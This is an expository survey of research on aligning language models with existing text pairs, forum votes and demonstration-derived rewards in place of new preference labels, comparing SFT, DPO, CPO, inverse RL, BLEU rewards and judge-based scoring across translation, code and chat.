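Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, asked whether human translations are still good enough to imitate. They tested ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter model already trained on human translations, on FLORES-200, a benchmark of human translations. The test covered both directions between English and five other languages. Two automatic quality models scored ALMA's translations and the human references against the source sentence alone. For translations into English, ALMA's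 output scored higher than the human reference on 73% of sentences according to one quality model and 60% according to the other. For translations from English, the figures were 42% and 35%.

However, the pairs in FLORES-200 were commissioned. Professionals translated sentences taken from English-language Wikimedia sites. When the task is translation into English, the reference is therefore the original sentence, and the model's input is a professional's translation of it. In the paper's main example, the Chinese text spells out the name of Haiti's provisional electoral council, while the English reference gives only the abbreviation CEP. Xu and colleagues count this as an omission, but the translator may have added the full name. The low scores into English therefore overstate how often human translators do worse than ALMA. The results out of English are a fairer test, and there the human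 translators still had a small lead.

Xu and colleagues then compared ways of training ALMA further. For each source sentence they took the human reference, GPT-4's translation and ALMA's own, and let the quality models pick the best and worst of the three. These comparisons are AI feedback. The researchers also added about 1,000 comparisons by people, which made little difference. Their new method, CPO, minimises

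loss = −log sigmoid(β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected)) − log π(chosen)

The first term is the DPO loss with the starting model π₀ removed to save memory and time. The second is the ordinary SFT loss on the better translation. The table gives average scores from one of the quality models on test sets from an annual translation competition.

| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Human references | 83.5 | 80.1 |
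| ALMA | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| ALMA + SFT on the best translations | 82.4 | 82.0 |
| ALMA + DPO | 82.1 | 81.4 |
| ALMA + CPO | 85.7 | 82.4 |

Training ALMA to imitate the best of three translations achieved about half of CPO's gain when translating into English and none of it when translating from English. DPO used the same comparisons as CPO but made ALMA slightly worse in both directions. The benefit of the comparisons therefore depended on the training method, and testing only DPO would have made the comparisons look useless.

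Xu and colleagues used the same quality models to choose the training data and grade the results, so they also had four bilingual speakers rate ALMA's English translations of 400 Chinese sentences, with and without CPO, on a scale from 0 to 6. CPO raised the average rating from 4.86 to 5.16. The translation with CPO was better in 37.5% of cases and worse in 22.2%, with the rest tied. This supports the finding, though only for one language and in the direction, into English, where the automatic scores improved less.

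The quality of the rejected translations mattered too. Replacing them with copies of the best translation, damaged by deleting and swapping words at random, lowered the average score for translation from English from 85.7 to 83.1. ALMA apparently learned more from good translations with small flaws than from obvious nonsense. A parallel corpus rarely contains such slightly flawed translations, but the model produces them itself, and in this case another model could recognise them. The last improvement in translation therefore required more than imitation, but hardly any human labelling.

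### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) presented much more favourable evidence for imitation. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small number of good demonstrations should be enough. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, most of which began as natural pairs, and used no preference training.

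| Source | Examples | Selection and editing |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | Top-voted answers, filtered by length and style |
| wikiHow | 200 | Articles sampled across categories, with some sections cut and openings reworded |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | Stories and poems chosen by hand from highly upvoted posts |
| An existing research dataset | 50 | One example from each of 50 tasks, some lightly edited |
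| The researchers | 200 | Prompts and answers written in a uniform assistant style |

Stack Exchange answers needed a score of at least 10 and a length of 1,200 to 4,096 characters. The researchers discarded answers that were written in the first person or referred to other answers, and removed links and images. They took no answers from Reddit's general question forum, which they judged too unreliable because witty replies often get more votes than informative ones. LIMA is therefore evidence about natural pairs that voters and researchers had carefully selected.

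In an experiment on smaller models, ChatGPT rated answers half a point more helpful on a six-point scale when the models were trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples rather than 2,000 unfiltered ones. Increasing the filtered data up to sixteenfold brought no clear improvement.

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's response equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response 57% of the time.

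The win over DaVinci003 is impressive for 1,000 examples, but it does not show that labels were unnecessary. DaVinci003 came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family and LIMA from the newer LLaMA, so better pre-training could account for the result. Zhou and colleagues did not train a version of LLaMA 65B on preference labels, which would have shown what labels could add to LIMA. They also wrote 230 of the test prompts. One group wrote these and another wrote training examples, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups had talked a good deal.

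As with the Reddit summaries, a model that fit human text more closely did not necessarily write better answers. During training, LIMA's predictions of unseen Stack Exchange answers got worse while its own responses improved. The researchers therefore chose which version of the model to keep by inspecting its answers to 50 prompts instead of using those predictions.

The existing pairs also left gaps that the researchers filled by hand. LIMA often lost track of longer conversations, so Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, ten written from scratch and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. They also wrote 13 examples that partly or fully refused harmful requests. LIMA then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused some openly harmful requests, but when a user planned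 to drug a neighbour's barking dog in secret, it explained how to give the dog an antihistamine.

### Web pages as answers to invented questions

The web contains many passages that would make good answers if somebody had asked the question. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, developed a method for turning them into training pairs:

1. Fine-tune a model on 3,200 demonstrations in reverse, so that it predicts the instruction from the response.
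2. Give it 502,000 passages from web pages and have it write an instruction that each passage would answer.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the 3,200 demonstrations in the normal direction, and have it rate every new pair from 1 to 5.
4. Fine-tune on the best pairs together with the original demonstrations, then use the improved model to rate all the pairs again.

After two rounds, 41,821 pairs remained in the top category. People had written the responses for their own purposes, but a model had written the instructions, so only the responses occurred naturally. The 3,200 demonstrations came from Open Assistant, a dataset that people created to train assistants, and the researchers kept only responses that human annotators had ranked first. The method therefore relied on human judgements of quality from the start, even though it used no preference training.

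The data were again useful only after selection. Adding more web passages without using the ratings to select them brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. When the ratings were used, performance kept rising as the data grew, whereas it plateaued in LIMA. The selected web pairs alone were no better than an equal number of Open Assistant demonstrations, and the large gains came from combining the two.

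Unlike LIMA, the resulting model, Humpback, can be compared with an RLHF model built from the same base model. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Humpback from Llama 2 70B, which Meta had used to build Llama 2 Chat with RLHF. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model, and preferred Humpback's 87.9% of the time and Llama 2 Chat's 92.7% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these figures imply that Llama 2 Chat would win about 63% of direct comparisons with Humpback. Humpback used about 3,000 annotated examples, while Llama 2 Chat used about 1.4 million. This is good evidence that existing text can greatly reduce the need for annotation, but not eliminate it.

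Results for the 33-billion-parameter models support the same conclusion. A model fine-tuned on Open Assistant's demonstrations won 55.0% of the time, and RLHF on Open Assistant data raised this to 66.5%. Humpback, trained with selected web passages and no RLHF, reached 79.8%, so the passages improved the assistant more than the preference labels did.

The leaderboard may overstate Humpback's quality because of answer length. The web passages averaged 1,663 characters, against 1,072 for the Open Assistant responses, and GPT-4 may prefer longer answers. Human judges broadly agreed with GPT-4, but they might have the same preference. The leaderboard also uses ordinary requests, so it would mostly fail to measure what Llama 2 Chat learned from its preference labels about harmful ones. On 30 sensitive prompts, Humpback usually answered cautiously or refused. Its answers tended to be safer when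 the prompt asked for the style of the Open Assistant examples, which suggests that much of the caution came from those human-written demonstrations.

### Code: when selection is enough

Much of the evaluation of code can be automated. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), Yin, Ni and colleagues predicted that SFT is sufficient when a program can verify that a solution is optimal, for example by checking that it passes every test. They expected SFT followed by DPO to do best when a better solution might always exist, as with speed.

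The researchers tested this on six small models (1 to 7 billion parameters), using problems from programming websites. The candidate solutions came from human programmers and three larger models. For most of the six goals, the researchers used tests and software tools to choose a better and a worse solution to each problem. For security, they inserted vulnerabilities into sound programs. So no annotator expressed a preference, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. SFT used only the better solution, while DPO used both.

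The table shows results averaged over the six models. Security has its own benchmark. Every other figure is the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts passed every test and met the goal.

| Goal | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| Secure | 73.0 | 86.8 | 74.6 | 87.0 |
| Free of common design flaws | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
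| Faster than the reference | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| Simpler than the reference | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Shorter than the reference | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 |

Adding DPO to SFT did not improve correctness for any of the six models and usually reduced it, which supports the first half of the prediction well. The evidence for the second half is weaker than Yin and colleagues suggest. The combination beat SFT alone on speed for four models, but by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two problems out of 500, and it did worse by 2.6 points on another model. SFT alone also did better on simplicity.

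DPO looks better if we count only programs that pass all their tests. Among those, the combination raised the share that were faster than the reference from 83.6% to 86.2%, and the share that were shorter from 92.6% to 96.0%. So DPO tended to improve the working programs but made them slightly rarer. Yin and colleagues attribute the loss of working programs to a known drawback of DPO, which is that it can shift probability to responses outside the comparison. In training, DPO lowered the probability of both solutions and shifted it towards responses the model already favoured.

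SFT succeeded here on examples that a tool had already selected by comparing the candidates and keeping the best, so the models benefited from the comparisons without ever seeing a rejected solution. Yin and colleagues did not train on a random sample of the programmers' answers, which is what a developer would have without the tests. Where tests exist, though, annotators seem to have little to add on any of these six goals. SFT was also faster, taking 122 minutes to train for correctness compared with 344 for the combination.

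### Cost, reference quality and the strength of the model

Xu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both fine-tuned on the better answers and then tried adding the worse ones for comparison. The comparisons clearly helped in translation, at least with CPO, but mostly did not help in code. The difference in methods may explain some of this, and so may the strength of the starting models. ALMA already translated about as well as the human references, so it had little to gain from imitating good translations. The code models could solve only about 12% of the problems, so almost any correct program was better than what they would have written. Imitation should help as long as the demonstrations are clearly better than the model's own attempts.

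The older results are therefore hard to apply to current models, which are far stronger than any in these experiments. A typical forum answer that was good enough for LLaMA to imitate in 2023 may now be worse than a current model's own first attempt. Records by experts in difficult fields should stay useful for longer. A developer would need to check either kind of pair against the particular model being trained, and the result could change with the next model.

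None of the experiments gave the competing methods equal budgets. Labeling for the Reddit study took thousands of hours, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days. At the $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison that the Skywork researchers reported, 64,832 comparisons would cost between $6,500 and $45,000, and the hours involved suggest a figure near or above the top of that range. The same money could have paid people to pick out the best TL;DRs for SFT. Checking whether this worked as well as comparing model outputs would help show whether human judgement of quality is valuable whichever texts people judge, or whether labels must concern the model's own mistakes.

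The experiments also provide little evidence about how many labels a given number of pairs can replace. Stiennon and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 but kept the Reddit pairs fixed. They found that each doubling of the comparisons made the reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Li and colleagues varied the amount of web text but did no preference training. To measure how many labels the pairs replace, a developer would have to vary the number of pairs and the number of labels on the same starting model.

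## Experiments that turn existing pairs into a reward

SFT teaches a model to reproduce existing answers. Researchers have also used those answers to score text that the model writes itself. For the question about removing duplicates from a Python list, the model would write several solutions of its own, and the posted solution would only help to decide which of them to reinforce. The procedure is a loop:

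1. Take the prompt from an existing pair and have the model write several responses.
2. Score each response with the help of the existing output.
3. Make the higher-scoring responses more probable.
4. Repeat with fresh responses from the updated model.

A common algorithm for the third step is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's score with the average score of responses to the same prompt. GRPO reinforces a response that scores 0.6 if the average is 0.4 and discourages it if the average is 0.8.

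Unlike SFT, the loop trains the model on its own mistakes. The scoring method determines whether it also avoids preference labels. Researchers have scored outputs by learning a reward from the demonstrations, measuring similarity to the existing output directly, and giving a judge model the existing output as a reference answer.

### Learning the reward from demonstrations

The IRL method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* learns its reward by comparing demonstrations with the model's own responses. Zeng and colleagues first tested it on summarizing Reddit posts. As demonstrations, they used 10,000 summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter RLHF model instead of the posters' own. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on these and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the larger model's. The small model won 24% of the comparisons after SFT and 33% after IRL.

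The second test used UltraChat's machine-generated conversations and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already been through SFT. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers a model grades out of ten, two rounds of IRL raised the score from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN, which skips the reward model, reached 6.16 after one round and fell to 3.29 after the second. In theory, a perfectly optimised second round of SPIN would have left the model unchanged.

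Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, found a way to skip the training of a reward model. They run SFT on a pre-trained model and define the reward as

r(response) = log(π_SFT(response)/π_base(response))

A response scores well if SFT made it more probable, so reinforcement learning on this reward pushes the model further in the same direction. Suppose SFT moved a model from 30% good, 40% mediocre and 30% harmful responses to 50% good, 40% mediocre and 10% harmful. With a KL penalty measured from the SFT model and a weight of 0.5, one of the two weights the researchers tried, the optimum is 77% good, 22% mediocre and 0.6% harmful. The method also amplifies harmful changes. If SFT had raised harmful responses from 10% to 20% at the expense of mediocre ones, reinforcement learning with the same penalty would raise them to 54%.

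The demonstrations were 326,000 examples from 11 instruction datasets that researchers had assembled to train models, so they were at best partly natural. The reinforcement learning used new prompts without answers. Mistral 7B averaged 30.0 over four benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 24.2 after longer SFT, 28.3 with SPIN and 32.4 with the self-derived reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B with a public reward model learned from preference data. On a test of instructions that a program can check, strict accuracy was 28.3% after SFT, 30.2% with the preference reward model and 37.4% with the self-derived reward. This result directly favors the self-derived reward over preference labels, but they reported the comparison only for instruction following and school mathematics, not for open-ended conversation, where the preference reward model would have had the best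 chance of helping.

Their conversation results suggest that the demonstrations mattered more than the reward. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares its own answers to 805 questions with another model's, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The self-derived reward raised Mistral's rate from 9.0% to 12.5%. Adding 9,000 GPT-4 answers to the SFT data raised it to 22.6%, and the self-derived reward then lowered it slightly, to 21.7%.

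*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) limits what the learned reward can depend on. Its method, PARED, reduces each response to eight numbers: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness by Google's Gemma 3 27B, the response's length, and the shares of five topics in its text. A simple classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to estimate the probability D that a response is a demonstration rather than the model's own. The reward is log D, and the researchers refit the classifier as the model changes.

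Despite the paper's title, the main demonstrations were 4,000 responses by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small assistant model, with the original. Excluding ties, the version trained with SFT alone won 79.0% of comparisons, and the version trained with SFT and then PARED won 85.8%. A version trained with SFT and then DPO won 82.0%, with GPT-5.1's responses as the chosen ones and the Qwen model's own as the rejected ones. The uncertainty ranges for PARED and DPO overlap.

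The researchers also tested whether the demonstrations added anything to Gemma's ratings. Maximising the plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness after SFT gave only 73.8%, so learning the features' weights from the demonstrations helped. But when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model instead, the plain average reached 75.9% and PARED only 61.8%. The value of the learned weights therefore seems to depend heavily on the model being trained.

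### Rewarding similarity to the existing output

Software developers leave unusually good natural pairs of bug reports and accepted fixes. Someone reports a bug, a developer proposes a change to the code in a GitHub pull request, and the project's maintainers merge the change if they accept it. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) collected about 11 million merged pull requests after filtering, and selected those that fixed a reported bug. The model receives the report and the relevant files and proposes an edit. The reward is −1 if the edit has the wrong format. Otherwise it is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the text of the edit matches the developer's, calculated with a standard Python text-comparison tool.

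The researchers used this reward to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO, then tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The trained model solved 41.0% of them, the best reported figure at the time for a model with under 100 billion parameters. To reach that figure, it generated 500 candidate fixes per issue, and tests it wrote helped select among them. The table shows a simpler comparison, in which each model received the right files and made one attempt.

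| | Correct format | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the original model came from learning the format. On issues where each model got the format right, the original fixed 44% and the trained model fixed 36%, though the original probably managed the format mostly on easier issues. A second version of the reward helps separate learning the format from learning to repair code. It gave credit only for an exact match with the developer's fix, which the model almost never achieved, so training taught it little except the format. The model trained with this reward formatted its edits about as well as the first trained model but fixed fewer bugs. Rewarding partial resemblance to developers' fixes must therefore have taught the first model something about repairing code.

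The comparison with SFT is less clear because the SFT model learned from the original Llama model's reasoning and edits, filtered using the developers' fixes, rather than from the fixes themselves. Its training also included general data. The lead of 5.2 percentage points, or 26 issues, therefore measures the difference between two ways of using natural pairs.

Training on bug fixes did not damage the model's other skills. With the similarity reward, its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, while the SFT model's fell to 54.0%. Most of that difference again came from formatting. When answers were read more leniently, the original model scored 70.9%, the SFT model 71.7% and the similarity-reward model 73.7%.

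Text similarity is a crude test of code because a correct fix can score badly if it takes a different approach from the developer's. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions. Similarity should be an even worse measure of quality for ordinary prose, which has far more ways to say the same thing.

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, tried it anyway with BLEU, an old measure from machine translation:

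BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the response's words that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. BP penalizes responses shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the meeting moved to Friday at noon". The response "the meeting moved to Monday at noon" gives the wrong day but has a BLEU score of 0.49. "They postponed it until midday on Friday" is correct but scores zero, because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference.

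Over many long responses, however, BLEU works surprisingly well. Chang and colleagues tested it on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. With five reference answers from strong models, BLEU picked the user's preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference data and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. With one reference from a very weak model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer, at 60.9%, which suggests that careless forum posts would make poor references.

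Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They drew 50,000 prompts, mostly about writing, from an existing collection, and trained on the 5,000 for which the starting model's responses had the lowest BLEU. People wrote 45.2% of the reference answers in the larger pool, and models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four sets of conversational prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge.

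| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's own assistant | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model and 61% on the smaller one. On Llama, BLEU slightly outperformed the reward model, but SFT outperformed both. Random rewards barely helped the larger Qwen model and harmed the smaller one, so BLEU itself contributed to the gains.

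Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses from two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model, without knowing which model wrote which response. One evaluator rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second evaluator preferred the other model's response in the remaining 47.5%. The results suggest that the models performed similarly, but 120 comparisons are too few to establish that they were equal.

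Chang and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen model with references written entirely by other models. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o4-mini gave the best results, which matched those of the reward model. This supports using good references in place of a reward model. However, they did not run an equivalent test with references written only by people, so it is unclear from this experiment how well those would work alone.

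### Giving a judge the original text

A judge model can recognise that two differently worded answers agree, which BLEU cannot. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, used one to extract comparisons from web text. Their method, PUGC, works as follows:

1. Take a passage from the web and have a language model write a question that a reader might have and the passage might answer.
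2. Have the same model discard questions that the passage does not answer.
3. Sample several responses to each remaining question from the model in training.
4. Have Prometheus, a judge model, score each response with the passage as the reference answer.
5. Train with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses.

Humpback also had a model write questions for existing passages, but it trained on the passages themselves. In PUGC the passage affects only the scores, so the model never imitates its wording.

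The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct using 60,000 passages from sources including general web pages and Stack Exchange. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure with 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and AI feedback, and used Prometheus to score the responses without a reference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
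|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.1% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, no reference | 26.6% |
| Questions from web passages, no reference | 31.1% |
| Questions from web passages, matching passage as reference | 35.9% |
| Questions from web passages, random passage as reference | 16.7% |

PUGC beat the baseline by 9.4 percentage points. About half of that gain came from using different questions, and the other 4.8 points came from the reference passages.

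Selecting passages for quality made little difference. With 25,600 passages, win rates stayed between 30.6% and 32.2% whether the researchers kept good passages, kept mediocre ones or did not filter. In LIMA and Humpback, by contrast, selection was essential. A plausible reason is that a clumsy passage can still contain the facts needed to rank two responses, even if it is a poor text to imitate.

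Tan and colleagues also tried book reviews from Goodreads, which readers had written for their own purposes. GPT-4 Turbo compared the resulting model with one trained on the same questions without the reviews as references. It preferred the model trained with references 27.1% of the time and the other 17.4%, with the remaining 55.5% tied. PUGC did not improve mathematics or coding, which Tan and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable web text and to the limits of Prometheus.

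### Hidden preference labels

All six methods avoid collecting new preference labels for the task, but most still rely indirectly on older labels because they use models already trained on human preferences or on the outputs of such models. Zeng and colleagues note in their 2026 tutorial that the "expert" supplying the demonstrations is sometimes a well-aligned model such as GPT-4.

| Experiment | Source of the existing outputs | Starting model | Scorer | Evaluator |
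|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, summaries | A model trained with RLHF | Pre-trained Pythia | Reward learned from the demonstrations | GPT-4 and a reward model trained on preference labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Instruction datasets, plus GPT-4 in some runs | Pre-trained Mistral and Llama | Ratio of SFT to pre-trained model | Automatic checks and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Wiliński and colleagues | GPT-5.1 and, in one test, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen and Gemma assistants | Classifier that uses Gemma's ratings | Gemini |
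| Wei and colleagues | Software developers | Llama assistant | Text similarity | Software tests |
| Chang and colleagues | People (45.2% of the pool) and models | Pre-trained Qwen; Llama after SFT | BLEU | GPT-4.1 mini and two co-authors |
| Tan and colleagues | Mostly web users | Mistral assistant | Prometheus | GPT-4 Turbo |

These dependencies do not all matter equally. A preference-trained evaluator plays no part in training the model, but it may favour the kind of answer that preference training produces. If it does, part of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 reflects the bias of its evaluator, GPT-4 Turbo.

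If the starting model has already learned from preference labels, the experiment measures what natural pairs add to those labels, not how well they work without them. PUGC's results suggest that earlier preference training can matter a lot. When Tan and colleagues started from a model that had only been through SFT, PUGC's lead over the UltraFeedback baseline shrank from 9.4 points to 2.0. But that model was also weaker in general, so the lack of preference training may not be the reason. Even with a pre-trained model, it can be hard to know what kind of training it has had. Chang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pre-training text, unlike Llama's, included instructions and answers.

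The most serious case is a preference-trained model that writes the demonstrations or scores the responses, because its learned preferences then shape the training signal. This applies to the summaries of Zeng and colleagues and to PARED. It may also apply to PUGC, which depends heavily on its judge. When Tan and colleagues replaced Prometheus with a reward model that ranks highly on a standard benchmark, the win rate fell to 16.1%, below that of the untrained model. They think Prometheus did better because it had learned to grade answers against a reference. The web passages were of little use without a suitable judge, so any estimate of what PUGC saves should include the cost of training that judge.

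*SWE-RL* is the strongest evidence that natural pairs can replace preference labels. People wrote the software fixes for their own purposes, a simple formula scored the model's attempts, and software tests checked whether they worked. The only preference labels involved were those used to train the starting model. But fixing software is a routine task, and the maintainers had already filtered the data by choosing which fixes to merge.

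### Do these rewards recognise style or quality?

A reward that separates demonstrations from a model's responses can favour any stylistic difference between them, such as the spelling mistakes of forum posters.

Wiliński and colleagues saw this happen with length. In one run they fitted PARED's classifier once, after SFT, and left it fixed. It had learned that longer responses were more likely to be demonstrations. During training the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier now ranked a random response from the model as more like a demonstration than a random real demonstration about 92% of the time. The win rate against the original model was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% from SFT alone.

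Refitting the classifier during training kept the average response near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8% win rate. This works because the refitted classifier stops rewarding extra length once the model's responses are longer than the demonstrations. But the classifier still rewards differences in style whether or not they improve quality. If the demonstrations were written in a consistently worse style than the model's responses, refitting would keep rewarding that style until the model adopted it.

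Recognising the source of a response is also easier than ranking responses. For the child audience, the classifier ranked a GPT-5.1 demonstration above a response by another model, GPT-OSS-20B, 91% of the time. When the classifier chose the best of 16 responses by GPT-OSS-20B, Gemini preferred its choice to a random alternative 62.7% of the time. For adults, the figures were 83% and 54.1%, and the second is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The 16 responses were often similar, which may explain part of the gap between recognising and ranking.

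One way to reduce the problem is to compare two versions of the same model. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method by Sun and van der Schaar that trains the classifier on the model's responses from before and after SFT, so the training data leaves out the human-written responses. *Self-Rewarding PPO* bases its reward on a similar comparison. But SFT also teaches the model the style of its demonstrations, so the model is still rewarded for habits it picked up from them.

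The objection is weaker when the reward depends on a reference for the particular prompt. PUGC's random passages came from the same collection as the matching passages, so they had the same general style. Yet using them lowered the win rate from 35.9% to 16.7%. The drop should have been small if Prometheus had mainly rewarded responses for sounding like web users. An irrelevant reference may also have confused the judge.

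In *BLEUBERI*, an automatic checker found that the model trained with BLEU made more accurate factual claims than both the SFT model and the model trained with the reward model on two of three question sets, and matched the reward-model-trained one on the third. This suggests that BLEU taught it more than phrasing. But the BLEU-trained version of the larger Qwen model began 27.1% of its responses with "Certainly!", which appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning amplified a tendency Qwen already had, since training with the reward model produced a similar excess of "Sure!". Some stylistic quirks therefore come from the training process rather than from the people whose text it uses.

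The reward model that Zeng and colleagues trained on demonstrations from UltraChat learned more than how to recognise where a response came from. They tested it on RewardBench, a collection of paired responses with known preferences, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose from 37% to 80% on ordinary conversation, from 50% to 63% on harder conversation and from 74% to 88% on reasoning. On safety, however, it fell from 62% to 49%, no better than guessing.

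## Studies of forum votes as ready-made comparisons

A reward that comes from comparing demonstrations with a model's own responses can detect who wrote a text instead of how good it is. Comparing forum answers by their votes avoids this problem because people wrote both answers. The answer with fewer votes also gives an example of what readers liked less, whereas a single answer shows only what somebody thought worth posting.

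*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* measured how much a model gains from learning to compare better and worse outputs instead of only imitating the better ones. Anthropic's researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on pairs of outputs. Some models imitated the better output, while others learned to score it above the worse one with the Bradley-Terry loss. Both kinds then had to pick the better output in new pairs. The scoring models did much better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarization. There was little difference on tasks where an output is either right or wrong, such as writing a Python function that passes its tests. This fits the later finding by Yin and colleagues that DPO did not improve correctness over SFT.

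The researchers treat the popularity of a Stack Exchange answer as a matter of degree. A model trained to imitate answers must either learn from only the few best or copy many mediocre ones, whereas training on comparisons can use both the best answers and the mediocre ones.

### Preference model pre-training

The same paper introduced preference model pre-training, an extra stage between ordinary pre-training and training on labels:

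1. Pre-train a language model on general text.
2. Train it on millions of natural comparisons to score the preferred text higher.
3. Fine-tune it on a small set of preference labels.

For the second step, the Anthropic researchers built 5.8 million comparisons from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit and 1.4 million from Wikipedia's reverted edits. Each Reddit comparison paired two comment threads that differed only in the last comment. They used only forums they considered high-quality, and left out one where users judge each other's conduct, because it overlapped with a moral test they planned to run.

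They then fine-tuned on 500 or 5,000 comparisons from each of seven datasets and measured accuracy. For models above roughly a billion parameters, the extra stage clearly raised average accuracy with 500 comparisons, but by a smaller amount with 5,000. Smaller models did not seem to benefit with 500. The researchers plotted these gains but did not estimate how many labels the votes had saved. Only one of the seven datasets, the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, contains the kind of preference labels that developers pay for. The others are a commonsense benchmark and five sets of ethics questions, so the average across all seven is limited evidence that votes make preference labelling cheaper.

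Pre-training on the vote comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss alone helped when labels were very scarce, but with more labels the model ended up worse than one without this pre-training. The researchers suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as relying on a text's length. Adding the SFT loss on the preferred text solved the problem.

Coarser comparisons also worked better. The researchers replaced each comparison of A over B with two simpler ones, one saying that the tag "good" suits A better than "bad" does, and the other that "bad" suits B better than "good" does. On average this raised accuracy after fine-tuning by about 5% with 500 comparisons and 2% with 5,000. They suggest this is because voters' detailed rankings can conflict with the rankings the model has to learn next. To check this, they invented 676 symbols with an arbitrary order and pre-trained models on shuffled versions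 of it. Pre-training on a lightly shuffled order still helped a model learn the original, but pre-training on a heavily shuffled one was worse than none. If the same is true of votes, they reduce the need for labels only to the extent that voters and annotators rank things similarly.

### A small model trained on votes alone

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, found a case where voters and annotators disagreed. They trained a reward model with 220 million parameters on votes from 905,000 Stack Exchange questions. They also had several AI systems answer 500 difficult research questions, and at least three annotators compared each pair of answers. The reward model agreed with the majority of annotators 38.3% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In comparisons of GPT-4 with ChatGPT, annotators preferred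 GPT-4's answer 94% of the time, and the reward model agreed with them only 28% of the time.

Rosset and colleagues blame the unfamiliar style of machine-written answers, noise in the votes (popular answers tend to attract more votes) and a shortage of irrelevant answers on the forum. The worse answer in a forum comparison is rarely terrible, since hardly anyone posts a recipe under a question about Python. To fill the gaps, they constructed five more kinds of comparison:

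- an answer to the question over a popular answer to a related question;
- a ChatGPT answer written with search results over one written without them;
- a sound answer over a copy with plausible errors inserted;
- an answer based on relevant documents over one based on irrelevant documents;
- a combination of the two top-voted answers over an answer with fewer votes.

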